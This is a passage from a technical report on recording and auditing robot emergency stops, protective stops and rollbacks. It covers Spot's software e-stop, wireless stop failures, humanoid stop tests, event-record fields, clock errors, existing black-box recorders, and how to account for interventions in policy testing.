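6. If the silence continues past a later limit, the robot cuts power whatever position it is in. By default, according to the service's protocol file from Boston Dynamics (2022), this limit allows for the time the robot normally needs to settle, typically three to four seconds.

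A reply to the challenge shows that a responsive program is at the other end, but not that anyone is watching the robot. It also doesn't identify the sender, since flipping digits takes no secret key. The acknowledgement shows only that the robot received a stop level.

Someone reading the logs could be misled in several ways. An endpoint's first check-in always produces an "incorrect response" status because it has no challenge to answer yet, and Boston Dynamics says that users can ignore it. The main endpoint's timeout can be up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours), so a reader can learn little from "heartbeat active" unless the record includes the timeout. Since release 3.3, Spot can also run without the service, so a log with no check-ins may come from a robot that had no software stop in force.

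The documents also differ on what happens if someone changes the configuration while the motors are on. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* says the motors lose power abruptly, but the 2022 protocol file has an error code for refusing the change. The software release may explain the difference, which is another reason to record the release.

*E-Stop Service* gives no performance level for the service, and *Robot Services* describes it as a secondary mechanism that acts as a software stop. The name is still easy to misread, especially since the sample program in Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* puts a red STOP button on the screen.

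Spot's safety-rated stop is wired. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) describes a circuit that runs through the attachment port. Opening the circuit triggers a category 0 stop with a response time of at most 200 ms. The function has PL c and a category 1 architecture, with 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours. An integrator can connect an emergency button that complies with ISO 13850, but Boston Dynamics forbids connecting signals that aren't safety-related. The function is disabled if the port has only its protective cap on.

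The same manual lists loss of the controller's signal under "operational stop", separate from the safety-related stop. Spot sits after three seconds without contact and switches its motors off after eight. At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, it could cover 4.8 metres in those three seconds if its last command still applied. *Robot Services* therefore encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep renewing them.

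The wired and software stops also reset differently. After an emergency stop through the wired circuit, Spot needs a deliberate reset and restart. The software service permits motor power once every endpoint has registered and is checking in on time with NONE, and a program can do this without a person. A record of a timeout on Spot should therefore read "heartbeat timeout, settle then cut, no PL claimed". Calling it an e-stop would imply a human action, and perhaps a manual reset, that never took place.

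### A stop command that never arrives

A watchdog can work properly and still not detect a lost stop command. Negri's safety analysis describes a scenario, not a reported incident, in which a warehouse robot's emergency stop is sent by radio. Interference in the 2.4 GHz band, which Wi-Fi also uses, destroys the command. The watchdog doesn't trip, and because the system has no acknowledgements, the robot has no indication that a command was lost.

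He gives the cause in a single line. A likely mechanism is that interference lasting a few milliseconds destroys only the stop command, and the next heartbeat resets the watchdog's timer before the silence is long enough to trigger it. The operator's tablet then has a log of a stop sent at a certain time, while the robot has a log of uninterrupted contact, and both logs are accurate.

Negri's remedy is to have the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 ms. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender repeats the command up to three times. He requires every command to arrive within 50 ms. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, the maximum speed he gives, travels 100 mm in that time.

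Repetition can't guarantee delivery, because real interference comes in bursts, and one lasting a tenth of a second would destroy all four attempts. If interference instead destroyed one message in ten at random, all four would fail once in 10,000 commands. The acknowledgement lets the sender detect the failure and warn the operator. The robot still needs a watchdog for longer silences, with a timeout short enough to be useful. Negri presents the scheme as a framework in development and reports no field results.

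Spot's design handles this fault differently. Every check-in carries the current stop level, so if interference destroys one message containing CUT, the next repeats the command, provided the endpoint keeps sending it. For any wireless stop, an auditor needs both the time the operator's device sent the command and the time the robot received it, because either time alone would not reveal the scenario above.

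### When cutting the power is the wrong response

Most machines are not dangerous without power. A fixed arm with working brakes, for example, stays where it is. But a robot that balances needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power to stop it can make it fall.

Spot is a mild case because it is low and has four legs. On flat ground it lowers its body when it loses power, but on a slope or stairs it may tip over. When the arm is fitted, Boston Dynamics tells operators to allow at least 1.2 metres in front and behind and 2 metres on each side for a stop. The arm is designed to collapse because a stiff arm could flail or keep the robot from settling. Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* warns developers that breaking the motor-power circuit makes a standing robot fall to the ground.

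When Spot is on stairs, it tries to walk off them before performing an operational stop, overriding other movement commands. An auditor could easily mistake this movement for a failure to follow the stop command.

A humanoid is taller and has only two legs. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in 2026, some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a functional safety engineer warned that one without power could fall over and crush somebody. Neura Robotics says its humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem with a heavy wheeled base.

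The alternative is to keep the motors on and have the robot stand still. Fixed arms do something similar in a category 2 stop. Universal Robots explains that in this stop, the safety-related control system monitors that the arm stays at its stop position. If the arm drifts, the controller can still remove the power as a last resort, but doing this on a humanoid causes the fall that the stop was supposed to prevent.

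### The humanoid study and ISO 25785-1

Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how far the established methods apply to a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. Their robot picks up and drops a one-inch cube in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. Conveyors enclose most of the space, and a light curtain guards the open side.

The cell has one defined safety function, SF-1. When a person or the robot breaks the light curtain, or someone presses the e-stop, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill. It must not move again until an operator has cleared the curtain or released the button and then acknowledged the stop on a control panel. The robot must also stand still if the wireless link fails.

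The researchers aim for components capable of PL e and claim no performance level for the complete system. The certifiable part of their design ends where the stop command leaves the safety controller. The program that receives the command runs on the robot's ordinary computer, and the balancing policy has no established failure rate. In the Siemens reference design, two contactors act on the stop command instead. The robot also has an obstacle stop based on LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, but the researchers exclude it from the safety argument because they have not established its reliability or independence.

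The stop category is uncertain too. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the standing halt to category 1, but say a firm answer would require checking whether and when the robot removes power. Category 2 looks like the better fit because the motors have to stay on to hold the robot up, but ISO 13850 doesn't accept category 2 for an emergency stop. Until the category is confirmed, a record should describe the behaviour as "controlled standstill, power retained" and give the category as unverified.

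The robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, much longer than the electronics take to respond. If the stop demand comes while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first. The researchers calculate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain, including the measured wireless delay of at most 39 ms. If that delay reaches the 192 ms that the watchdog permits, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that ISO 13855 sets for placing light curtains, covers about 2 metres in that time. The cell's short side is 1.5 metres, and the robot may be walking towards the person as well.

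No published standard fills the gap. ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, is still in development. Mint reports that an ISO panel on the consequences of humanoids losing stability expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. The article doesn't give the standard's number, but the description fits ISO 25785-1. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer can work from a draft, and an auditor who finds ISO 25785-1 on a data sheet should ask which draft it refers to and who did the assessment.

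### What stop tests can establish

Ding and colleagues cut the communication link three times in each of four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting its wired connection and stopping the safety controller. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. These 12 successes are encouraging, but they are too few to rule out that the robot is fairly unreliable.

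If a stop fails with probability $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Stops without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per stop |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Even 600 clean stops are therefore consistent with a failure rate of one in 200. They are also the wrong kind of evidence for a performance level, which is a failure rate per hour of operation. If the packing cell's team tests the stop ten times per eight-hour day, the 600 tests take 480 hours, and the upper bound on the hourly rate is about 3 divided by 480, or 0.006 failures per hour. PL d requires a rate below one in a million, so the bound is more than 6,000 times too high.

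To show a rate that low by testing alone, the team would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one cell running day and night, or about four months for a thousand identical cells. A large fleet could in principle accumulate those hours, but the operator would have to detect every dangerous failure, including any fault that stays hidden until the safety function is next needed, and a software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

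The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Six hundred stops over a strong wireless signal are poor evidence that a stop will work during interference. If a humanoid falls only when the stop command arrives at one moment in its stride, the tests may never include that moment.

Tests are much better at finding serious defects. If a stop fails one time in ten, 60 tests have a 99.8% chance of exposing the problem. Tests also provide the stop times that later audits depend on and show how the machine reacts to a specific fault, such as a disconnected antenna.

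The claim about the hourly rate therefore has to rest mainly on design analysis, meaning the ISO 13849-1 calculation and evidence of how the developers wrote and checked the software. Spot's wired stop has a stated rate equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 104 years, which can be supported without testing the stop for that long. The G1's balancing policy has no comparable component data, so the only evidence is the 12 trials and their 22% bound.

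## Recording an emergency stop

An auditor needs an event record of each emergency stop, whatever the stop's performance level (PL). A log line such as "E-stop, 14:02:11" is too short because it could mean that someone pressed the button, that the safety controller reacted, or that the arm came to rest. In a faulty stop, only one of these may have happened.

A useful record lists these steps separately and in order. The fields below apply to both emergency stops and protective stops. Reset and restart have their own event records, linked to the stop, because they may happen hours later.

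| Field | Component that supplies it | Why an auditor needs it | What a missing entry can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the demand | Motion controller; planner or policy for its last command | Speed, load and posture affect the stop time | No fair comparison with the validated stop time is possible |
| Configuration and software versions | Each component, for itself | Validation applies only to the setup that somebody tested | The auditor has to rely on change records |
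| Source of the demand | Safety controller, or the program that sent a request | Separates a button press from a safeguard or a program | A power or wiring fault may have stopped the arm |
| Controller input | Safety controller | Shows that the demand arrived | The demand never arrived, or the controller keeps no event log |
| Output switched | Safety controller | Shows that the controller responded, and when | If there is an input entry, the controller may have failed to respond |
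| Drive confirmation | Drives | Shows when the motors lost power | The stop category is unverified |
| Standstill | Motion controller or a separate motion sensor | Marks the end of the stop time | Nothing proves that the arm stopped |
| Reset | Safety controller; an identification system for the person | Shows where and when somebody cleared the stop | If the arm moved later, somebody may have bypassed the reset |
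| Restart | Motion controller or safety controller | Separates a deliberate start from movement on reset | If the arm moved later, it may have started by itself |

Every time in the record also needs the name of the clock it came from and an estimate of its error.

A blank field could mean that nothing happened, that nobody installed the sensor, that the sensor had failed, or that its message got lost. For cars, the UN regulation on event data recorders, which store data from the seconds around a crash, requires the recorder to store the failure state of any system or sensor that had failed at the time, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A robot's recorder could use four entries: "no event", "not fitted", "failed" and "not received". The auditor would then know to search for missing data when the entry is "not received", but not when it is "not fitted".

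### Before the demand

Nobody knows when a stop will come, so the recorder has to keep a short history in memory, continually overwrite the oldest data, and save the history when a stop occurs. This takes little space. For a six-axis arm, ten seconds of position and speed for every joint, sampled every 4 ms, comes to 30,000 numbers, or about 120 kilobytes.

Payload is the least reliable value in this history. The motion controller usually has only the value someone entered, so if the arm picks up a heavier box than planned, the recorded load is too low and an auditor can't tell from the record why the stop was long.

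Many safety controllers calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole safety program and its settings. If the checksum at the time of the stop differs from the one in the validation report, the program or settings have changed since validation, and the validated stop time may no longer apply. The recorder should read the checksum and the software versions from the running components, not from a release list.

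The record should state when the policy issued its last command, when the motion controller accepted it, and what happened to it. The possible outcomes can come from Or's scheme, in which a check on the proposed action can authorize, modify or block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. The record should also list commands that were still waiting when the stop came, because a waiting command could move the arm after the reset. Without this information, an auditor can't tell whether the arm was following the policy or a technician with a handset.

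### From the demand to the outputs

The source field should name the specific device, such as "light curtain, open side", and the kind of stop it triggers. If a device has two channels, the record should include both, because a real press normally opens both contacts almost together, while a loose wire opens only one. The packing cell's button has only one channel, so an auditor would need a witness or a wiring inspection to tell a press from a loose wire.

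The light curtain takes some milliseconds to react to a broken beam, and the safety controller detects the break only when its own input changes. Unless the curtain keeps its own log, the engineer has to calculate the time of the demand by subtracting the response time on the data sheet from the time of the input change.

Ding and colleagues label each figure in their humanoid's timing budget as specified, configured or measured. An event record can use the same labels, so that nobody later mistakes a data-sheet value for a measured one.

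The next field, "outputs off", means the controller has withdrawn the signals that permit motion. The drives have yet to respond, and the arm is usually still moving.

### From the outputs to standstill

The record should include both the stop category the designer intended and the category the machine achieved. The order in which the arm stopped and the motors lost power determines the category achieved. If the motors lost power while the arm was still moving, the stop was in effect category 0.

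An intended category 1 stop can turn into something closer to category 0. Some drives allow a fixed time for braking and then cut the power whether or not the motor has stopped. With a heavy load, that time may run out before the motor stops. An auditor can detect this only if the drives report when the power went off.

Standstill needs a definition, for example that all six joint speeds have stayed below a small threshold for 20 ms, and it has to match the one used in validation. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, on the positioning of safeguards, ends the response time when the machine achieves "the intended risk reduction", and notes that parts may still be moving at that point. If the builder measured the time until the arm slowed to a harmless speed, but the recorder waits for complete rest, every recorded stop will look too long.

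Encoders generally sit on the motors, so they can miss a slipping belt or a tool that has come loose.

### Reset and restart

A reset entry should include the time, the panel or handset used, and every stop condition that the reset cleared. It should also show whether the light curtain was clear and the emergency stop button released at that moment. The operator's name has to come from another source, such as a badge reader or a login.

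The location of the reset matters because someone might still be inside the cell. ISO 13855 sets requirements for where reset and restart controls are placed, taking into account that someone may reach for them from inside the safeguarded space. A reset from a fixed panel outside the cell is fair evidence that the operator was outside, but a portable handset could have been used from inside.

The record of a restart should include the restart command, its sender and the first measured movement afterwards. Auditors are safer searching for measured movement, because a search for restart commands alone will miss an arm that moved without one.

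### The packing cell's protective stop

When the worker reached through the light curtain, the invented packing cell's recorder stored this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State before the demand | Arm moving under the policy, with ten seconds of joint data | Measured by the motion controller |
| Demand | Light curtain, open side, 0 ms | Calculated from the specified response time |
| Controller input | 15 ms | Measured by the safety controller |
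| Outputs off | 25 ms | Measured by the safety controller |
| Drive confirmation | Not fitted | The drives do not report to the recorder |
| Standstill | 420 ms | Measured by the motion controller |
| Stop category | Intended 1, achieved unverified | Configured |

The stop took 420 ms, 70 ms longer than the validated 350 ms. The arm took 395 ms to reach standstill after the outputs switched off, so the stop would have been too long even if the sensing and logic had reacted instantly. Either the arm braked more slowly than it did at validation, or the two controllers' clocks are out of sync.

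It is normal for some stops to take slightly longer than the builder's 350 ms. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, an engineer who measures the response time uses the highest of ten measurements. If the builder got the 350 ms that way, an eleventh stop under the same conditions would have a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding it. A record of 352 ms would be no cause for alarm, but an excess of 20% would be.

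### What the longer stop does to the safety distance

A light curtain has to stand far enough from the hazard that the arm stops before a person can get there. For many years, engineers calculated this distance with the formula

$$S = K \times T + C$$

where $S$ is the distance in millimetres, $K$ the speed of the approaching person, $T$ the stop time in seconds, and $C$ an allowance for how far a hand gets past the curtain before a beam detects it.

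The formula has changed. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) gives 21 November 2024 as the publication date of the current edition, and Pilz gives its formula as

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

Controls, Drives & Automation explains that $D_{DS}$ replaces $C$ and now depends on whether a person could reach over, through or under the curtain's detection field. $Z$ is a further supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty, reflections and weakening brakes.

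$K$ is 2,000 mm per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. If the calculation with 2,000 gives more than 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 instead, provided that the final distance is at least 500 mm. The packing cell qualifies, since 2,000 × 0.350 is 700 mm. With both supplements set to zero, the old and new formulas agree:

$$1{,}600 \times 0.350 = 560 \text{ mm}$$

$$1{,}600 \times 0.420 = 672 \text{ mm}$$

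The curtain stands 600 mm from the hazard, which is 40 mm more than the validated stop time requires but 72 mm less than the recorded one does. At that distance, the longest allowable stop time is 375 ms (600 mm ÷ 1,600 mm/s).

Setting both supplements to zero gives the most favourable case. In the 2010 edition, $C$ was $8 \times (d - 14)$ for a curtain that detects objects down to $d$ millimetres across, where $d$ is at most 40, so it was zero only for a very fine curtain. For a common 30 mm model, $C$ was 128 mm, and with that model the packing cell's curtain would have been too close from the first day. An auditor should take both supplements from the design file and treat a missing value as a gap in the file.

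The distance comes from a design rule that assumes a fixed walking speed. A shortfall of 72 mm means that the curtain no longer gave the protection the rule requires, but it does not establish whether the worker's hand came near the arm.

### How wrong the clocks can be

The stop time is the end time minus the start time. If both come from one clock, it doesn't matter whether that clock is an hour behind. In the packing cell, the start time comes from the safety controller and the end time from the motion controller, so any difference between their clocks changes the measured stop time by the same amount.

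Two smaller errors add to this. The 15 ms between demand and input is the longest delay the data sheet allows, so the beam may have broken up to 15 ms later than recorded. Samples are taken every 4 ms, so the arm may have stopped just after the previous sample, up to 4 ms earlier than recorded. The true stop time could therefore be as short as 401 ms even with perfect clocks. If the last check found that the clocks agreed to within 5 ms, the range is 396 to 425 ms. The whole range is above 375 ms, so the finding that the curtain is too close still holds.

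If the clocks disagreed by just over 26 ms, the actual stop time could be as low as the permitted 375 ms. Cheap clocks commonly drift apart by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so two left unsynchronized would disagree by 26 ms after about 22 minutes.

Engineers usually synchronise the controllers' clocks over the network, which can keep them within a few milliseconds of each other or better. The record should then include the time of the last successful synchronisation and the clock difference measured at that time. Engineers can also check the offset by wiring one safety controller output to a spare input on the motion controller. Both controllers then log the same pulse, and the difference between the two timestamps is the offset.

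If synchronisation moves a clock forward by 50 ms while the arm is braking, the stop appears 50 ms too long. Each component should therefore also log a counter that only runs forward and is never adjusted, along with a sequence number for every entry so that lost or reordered entries can be detected.

### The emergency stop at 900 ms

The colleague pressed the e-stop 900 ms after the beam broke. By then the arm had been at rest for 480 ms and the outputs were already off. The button press still needs its own event record because it has a different source, it latched a second stop condition that someone had to clear, and it counts towards the wear on the button.

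Many fields in the record of the button press will correctly hold "no event". The stop time is not applicable, and entering it as 0 ms would misleadingly lower the button's average stop time. Keeping only the most recent stop is a worse mistake, because the press then overwrites the curtain event and the 420 ms recorded for it is lost.

The distance formula doesn't apply to the e-stop button. Someone may also put the 900 ms into it, get 1,440 mm and wrongly report the curtain as 840 mm too close. ISO defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the point where a person actuates the protective device and the hazard zone that keeps the body from reaching the hazard before the dangerous function ends. This works for a curtain because anybody who approaches through it sets it off. An e-stop may be behind the person in danger or in somebody else's hands, and no mounting distance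 can allow for the time a colleague takes to notice the danger.

The standard's list of safeguards fits this reading. It covers light curtains, laser scanners, pressure-sensitive mats, interlocking guards and certain controls that start a hazardous motion, but it does not name emergency stop devices. An auditor can compare the time from press to standstill with the button's validated value in the design file. That time can't be measured for this press because the arm wasn't moving.

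### What existing recorders store

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in 2017 and called it an Ethical Black Box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that records, among other data, the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can find out why the robot made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft standard for robots that interact socially with people.

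The draft has one record about the robot, one about the state of the storage, and a long series of robot data records. The data records can include each actuator's commanded and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images, typed or spoken commands, and a decision code with a reason. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's operation. Once the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

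Recording demanded and actual positions separately is right for a stop, and an arm's recorder should also copy the one-way design. But almost every field in the draft is optional, including both positions. The suggested interval for motor data is two seconds, so the packing cell's whole 0.9-second sequence, from the broken beam to the pressed button, could fall between two samples. The draft has no standard field for a safety input, a switched output, a stop category or a reset, although manufacturers can add fields. The decision reason field is also less useful with a learned policy, which produces no reason unless the developers add a way to generate one, and that reason may not be the real cause.

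The draft's own sample log contains a timing fault, presumably a copying error. A "Halt" command has the time 08:40:27.100, and a "Run" command eight records later has the same time, even though it sits between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. In a real log, an auditor would have to decide whether to trust the record's time or its position.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in every car with a system that keeps it in its lane without further input from the driver. The DSSAD stores a flag for each event the regulation lists, such as the activation of the lane-keeping system, a request that the driver take over, or a severe failure. With each flag, it stores the reason, the date, the time and a way to identify the software that was present.

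The reasons recorded by a car's Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) are a good model for recording the source of a stop demand. When a driver switches the automated system off, the DSSAD records whether they used the dedicated control, the steering, the accelerator or the brake. A robot recorder that similarly distinguished the sources of its stops would be better than one with a single "stopped" flag. Investigators must also be able to read the DSSAD's data when the car's main power is gone, and the DSSAD must be able to signal to the driving system that it is working. A robot cell could use such a signal to refuse an automatic start while the recorder is dead, so long as the recorder can never delay a stop.

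The DSSAD's timing is far too coarse for an arm. It stores whole seconds, accurate to plus or minus one second. The regulation requires events with the same timestamp to remain in order, so the record would preserve the packing cell's sequence but not its durations. The DSSAD also flags the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops or otherwise reduces the risk because the driver hasn't responded, but it has no flag for the manoeuvre's end or for standstill.

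These limits follow from its purpose. According to a UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the main aim is to monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. A separate event data recorder stores measurements of the car's motion.

| What a robot arm needs | Ethical Black Box draft | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Times to a few milliseconds | Timestamps in milliseconds, but motor data every 2 seconds by default | Whole seconds, ±1 second |
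| Source of the demand | Optional command text or decision code | Flag with a listed reason |
| Safety controller's input and output | No standard field | No |
| Measured motion to standstill | Optional actuator positions | No, left to another recorder |
| Stop category | No standard field | No |
| Reset and restart as separate acts | No standard field | No, only activation and deactivation of the system |
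| Software version | Optional, for the robot as a whole | Yes |

Newer vehicle rules go further. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the responsible UN forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. This regulation also requires a data storage system (UN News, 2026). During the drafting, one proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Such a window suits a robot cell well because images could show who was at the curtain and what the arm was holding, which no safety input can establish.

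### Counting interventions in robot tests

A company testing a new policy has a reason to leave emergency stops out of its records. If a supervisor halts the arm, moves a box by hand and lets the policy finish, the video still ends with a packed box even though the policy needed help.

*ETA*, the proposal for robots that AI agents direct, includes a checklist that requires the team to report every intervention and its time. If someone took over because of a risk, that remains a safety event, and nobody may edit the run to look like an autonomous success. A run with any physical intervention or safety stop counts as a failure in the success rate. If an equipment fault makes a run invalid under criteria fixed in advance, the team leaves it out of the success rate but still counts it.

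If the packing cell's policy finishes 90 of 100 test runs, but 15 of those needed human help or included a safety stop, its autonomous success rate is 75%, not 90%. Each intervention record should link to the matching stop record if there is one. Some interventions won't have one, such as when a supervisor straightens a box while the arm is waiting.

The ETA team's trials show why the record has to include the controller's data. During development on a UR5e arm, some sideways grasps ended in protective stops because the arm exceeded an acceleration limit. The team suspected the controller's tuning or the shape of the planned path, but could not establish the cause from the recordings it had kept. It concluded that it would need controller data and a controlled replay. The team had not yet completed a formal batch of real-robot runs under its checklist, so how well the rule works in practice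 is still unknown.

### Testing the record

A recorder can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, because the arm stops regardless. Testers can check it by triggering a stop with nobody in the cell and timing it with an instrument independent of the robot's computers. The instrument should start timing on a signal directly from the button's contact and finish on a signal from a sensor on the tool. A high-speed camera that can see both the button and the arm also works, and at 1,000 frames per second it resolves 1 ms.

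The test should cover more than one speed and more than one load. Three speeds and three loads, with ten button presses for each combination, make 90 stops. The test should also include stops triggered by the light curtain, and a few with the recorder switched off to confirm that the arm stops just as quickly without it.

For each stop, the tester subtracts the instrument's time from the recorded time. A constant difference is easy to correct, but one that varies from stop to stop is harder to correct and limits what the record can prove. In the packing cell, the validated 350 ms is only 25 ms below the 375 ms that the mounting distance allows, so if the recorder's error varies by 30 ms, its record can't be used to distinguish a compliant stop from a dangerous one.

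Four faults are common, and each leaves a recognisable pattern in the results.

**Unsynchronised clocks.** The difference grows steadily over hours or days, or jumps after somebody restarts a controller.

If the recorded stopping time barely changes with speed or load, while the instrument shows longer stops for a fast, heavily loaded arm, the software is logging "stopped" when it sends the stop command. In the packing cell, this fault would have produced a recorded time of 25 ms instead of 420 ms. The software should record standstill only from measured motion.

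A log may record every stop under the same code. To check for this, a tester can press the emergency stop button, break the light curtain, end a batch normally and tap stop on the tablet, then compare the four entries. If they are all "stop, code 17", auditors won't be able to tell emergency, protective and normal stops apart later. Often the safety controller does distinguish them, but the logging program discards the detail.

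**If the logger loses power with the drives**, its entries break off shortly after "outputs off", and standstill is missing from every stop that cuts the power. The joint sensors may share that supply, in which case keeping only the logger powered won't help. Both need a supply that stays on during a stop, or a battery that lasts until the arm is at rest and the last entry is in permanent storage. Testing only category 2 stops won't reveal this fault, because the power stays on throughout.

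## Recording a rollback

After a stop, a robot's software may try to reverse the interrupted motion. The attempt is a new movement with its own risks, so it needs its own event record, linked to the record of the stop.

### Why an arm cannot undo a motion

When a program changes a value in a database, the database keeps the old value and can restore it exactly until the program commits the change, or makes it final. The database normally hides the uncommitted change from other users, so nobody has acted on the new value and nothing outside the database needs correcting.

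A robot arm has no stored copy of its earlier surroundings to restore, and people and objects react to its motion while it is happening. Gao and colleagues add that a failed attempt may leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that supervises a robot while it works, and concludes that such software must actively restore safety because it cannot simply cancel a physical change.

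Database researchers met a milder form of the problem with jobs that run for hours, because hiding unfinished changes for that long blocks everyone else. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem split such a job into short transactions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, each of which commits at once. A compensating transaction $C_i$ goes with each step that may need reversing. If the job fails after step $j$, the system runs

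$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

Compensation undoes what a step was meant to achieve, but it may not restore the exact earlier state. Cancelling a flight booking frees the seat, but another customer may already have seen a full plane and bought a ticket elsewhere.

A saga's compensating action is a better model for a robot rollback than a plain undo, since taking a part back out of a box is also a new action with side effects. But sagas rely on the compensation eventually succeeding. A program can usually repeat a cancellation until it goes through, whereas a robot that tries again to pull a crushed part out of a box may crush it further.

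Laursen, Schultz and Ellekilde applied reverse execution to robot assembly in 2015. When an assembly step fails, their robot runs its program backwards to an earlier point and then tries again. This works for a peg that has jammed at the edge of a hole, since pulling it back out often frees it, but not for a plastic clip that can't be pulled out once it has snapped in.

A learned policy has no list of program steps to run backwards, so Landeg and Tambe's controller reverses the recorded motion, and other methods choose a recent state to return to. In both cases, software picks the destination while the robot is working. The record has to include that destination because an auditor can't look it up in the program afterwards.

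### Reversing, retreating, compensating and resuming

A log entry that reads "rollback" could describe any of four actions, and each leaves something different for a person to check.

| Action | What the packing cell's arm would do | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the path | Retrace its recorded motion from the box towards the parts tray | Objects that have moved since, perhaps into the path |
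| Retreating to a safe pose | Go to a fixed position away from the box, by any clear route | The unfinished task and anything in the gripper |
| Compensating for an effect | Take a misplaced part out of the box | Damage to the part or the box |
| Resuming the task | Continue packing from where it stopped | Whether the scene still matches what the policy expects |

The one advantage of reversing is that the arm has just passed through the same space without hitting anything, and this advantage shrinks the longer people are in the cell. Retreating to a safe pose may take the arm through space it has not visited, and a pose that is generally safe may be wrong in a particular emergency. If the arm has trapped a hand against the box, the direction of the retreat determines whether it frees or crushes the hand. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian when it pulled over after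 a collision while she was still underneath the car.

Designers can also put several actions under one label. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* gives each robot skill a manifest, a short file that lists what the skill needs, how risky it is and how to roll it back. The sample manifest for grasping an object gives the rollback as "release and retract", which is harmless if the object is resting on a table but drops it if the robot is holding it half a metre in the air.

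The record should name each action separately, even if the software treats them as one. The arm may complete the release and then fail to retract, and a single entry would hide this.

### What the record must hold

| Field | What it should contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or estimate that started the rollback, and its time | Nobody can tell a planned retry from a response to a fault |
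| Authority | The person or rule that permitted it, and whether the permission was still valid | The policy may have moved the arm without permission |
| Target state | Joint angles, gripper state and load, and how the software chose them | "Returned to start" has no testable meaning |
| Return-path check | Method, result, and the time of the data it used | An old image can pass for a fresh one |
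| Path commanded | The full path and speed, not only its end point | An auditor can't tell a reversal from a new route |
| State reached | Measured joint angles and gripper state after standstill | The target can pass for a result |
| Effects left behind | Contacts, moved or dropped objects, damage, and what nobody checked | Readers take silence for "none" |
| Outcome | Completed, partial or failed | Any attempt can pass for a success |

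Records can easily omit the authority for a rollback when the policy starts it. Qin and colleagues describe several ways of involving a person: approval before every action, approval only for risky ones, the power to interrupt, the power to take over, and review afterwards. The record can include which arrangement was in force. An entry such as "Standing permission, no individual approval" is sufficient and much more useful than a blank.

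The target should include all six joint angles because an arm can often put its tool in the same place with its elbow in different positions. It should also include the load. An arm that goes out empty and returns holding a long part sweeps through more space on the way back, so its outward path may be too narrow for the return.

The recorder must fill in the "state reached" field from measurements. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot placing a mug, where the planned position is a goal and not an observed outcome. If a program copies the target into the field after sending its last command, the record looks complete but contains no evidence of the state actually reached.

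Each outcome needs a fixed definition, agreed before anything goes wrong. For the packing cell, "completed" could mean that the tool stopped within 5 mm of its target with every joint within one degree. "Partial" would mean that the arm moved back but stopped outside those limits. "Failed" would cover an arm that made no progress or one whose final position nobody can establish, since both require an inspection before the arm moves again.

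These definitions deliberately leave out the surroundings. If an arm reaches its target exactly but knocks over a stack of boxes on the way, the outcome is "completed" and the boxes go under "effects left behind". Camera images from before and after the rollback would help to fill in that field. If no camera covers the area, the entry should be "not checked".

### When permission ends partway through a motion

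A robot may have to abandon a motion even when nobody is in danger, such as when a supervisor withdraws a faulty policy version or a customer cancels the order the arm is packing. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for automation engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorized.

Stopping a robot midway through an action can create new risks. An arm that halts with a part halfway into a box may bend the part, and a suction gripper that loses its vacuum drops whatever it is holding. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends approved exit states, which are conditions in which a machine may end an action after losing permission to continue. Engineers choose them in advance for each stage of the action.

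Some exits may already exist. PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, can define them, as can safety functions and fail positions (the positions that valves and similar devices take when they lose power). Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to verify how much these cover. A machine-wide state such as "stopping" may well not specify what the arm should do with the part in its gripper.

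For the packing cell, the list of exits could look like this:

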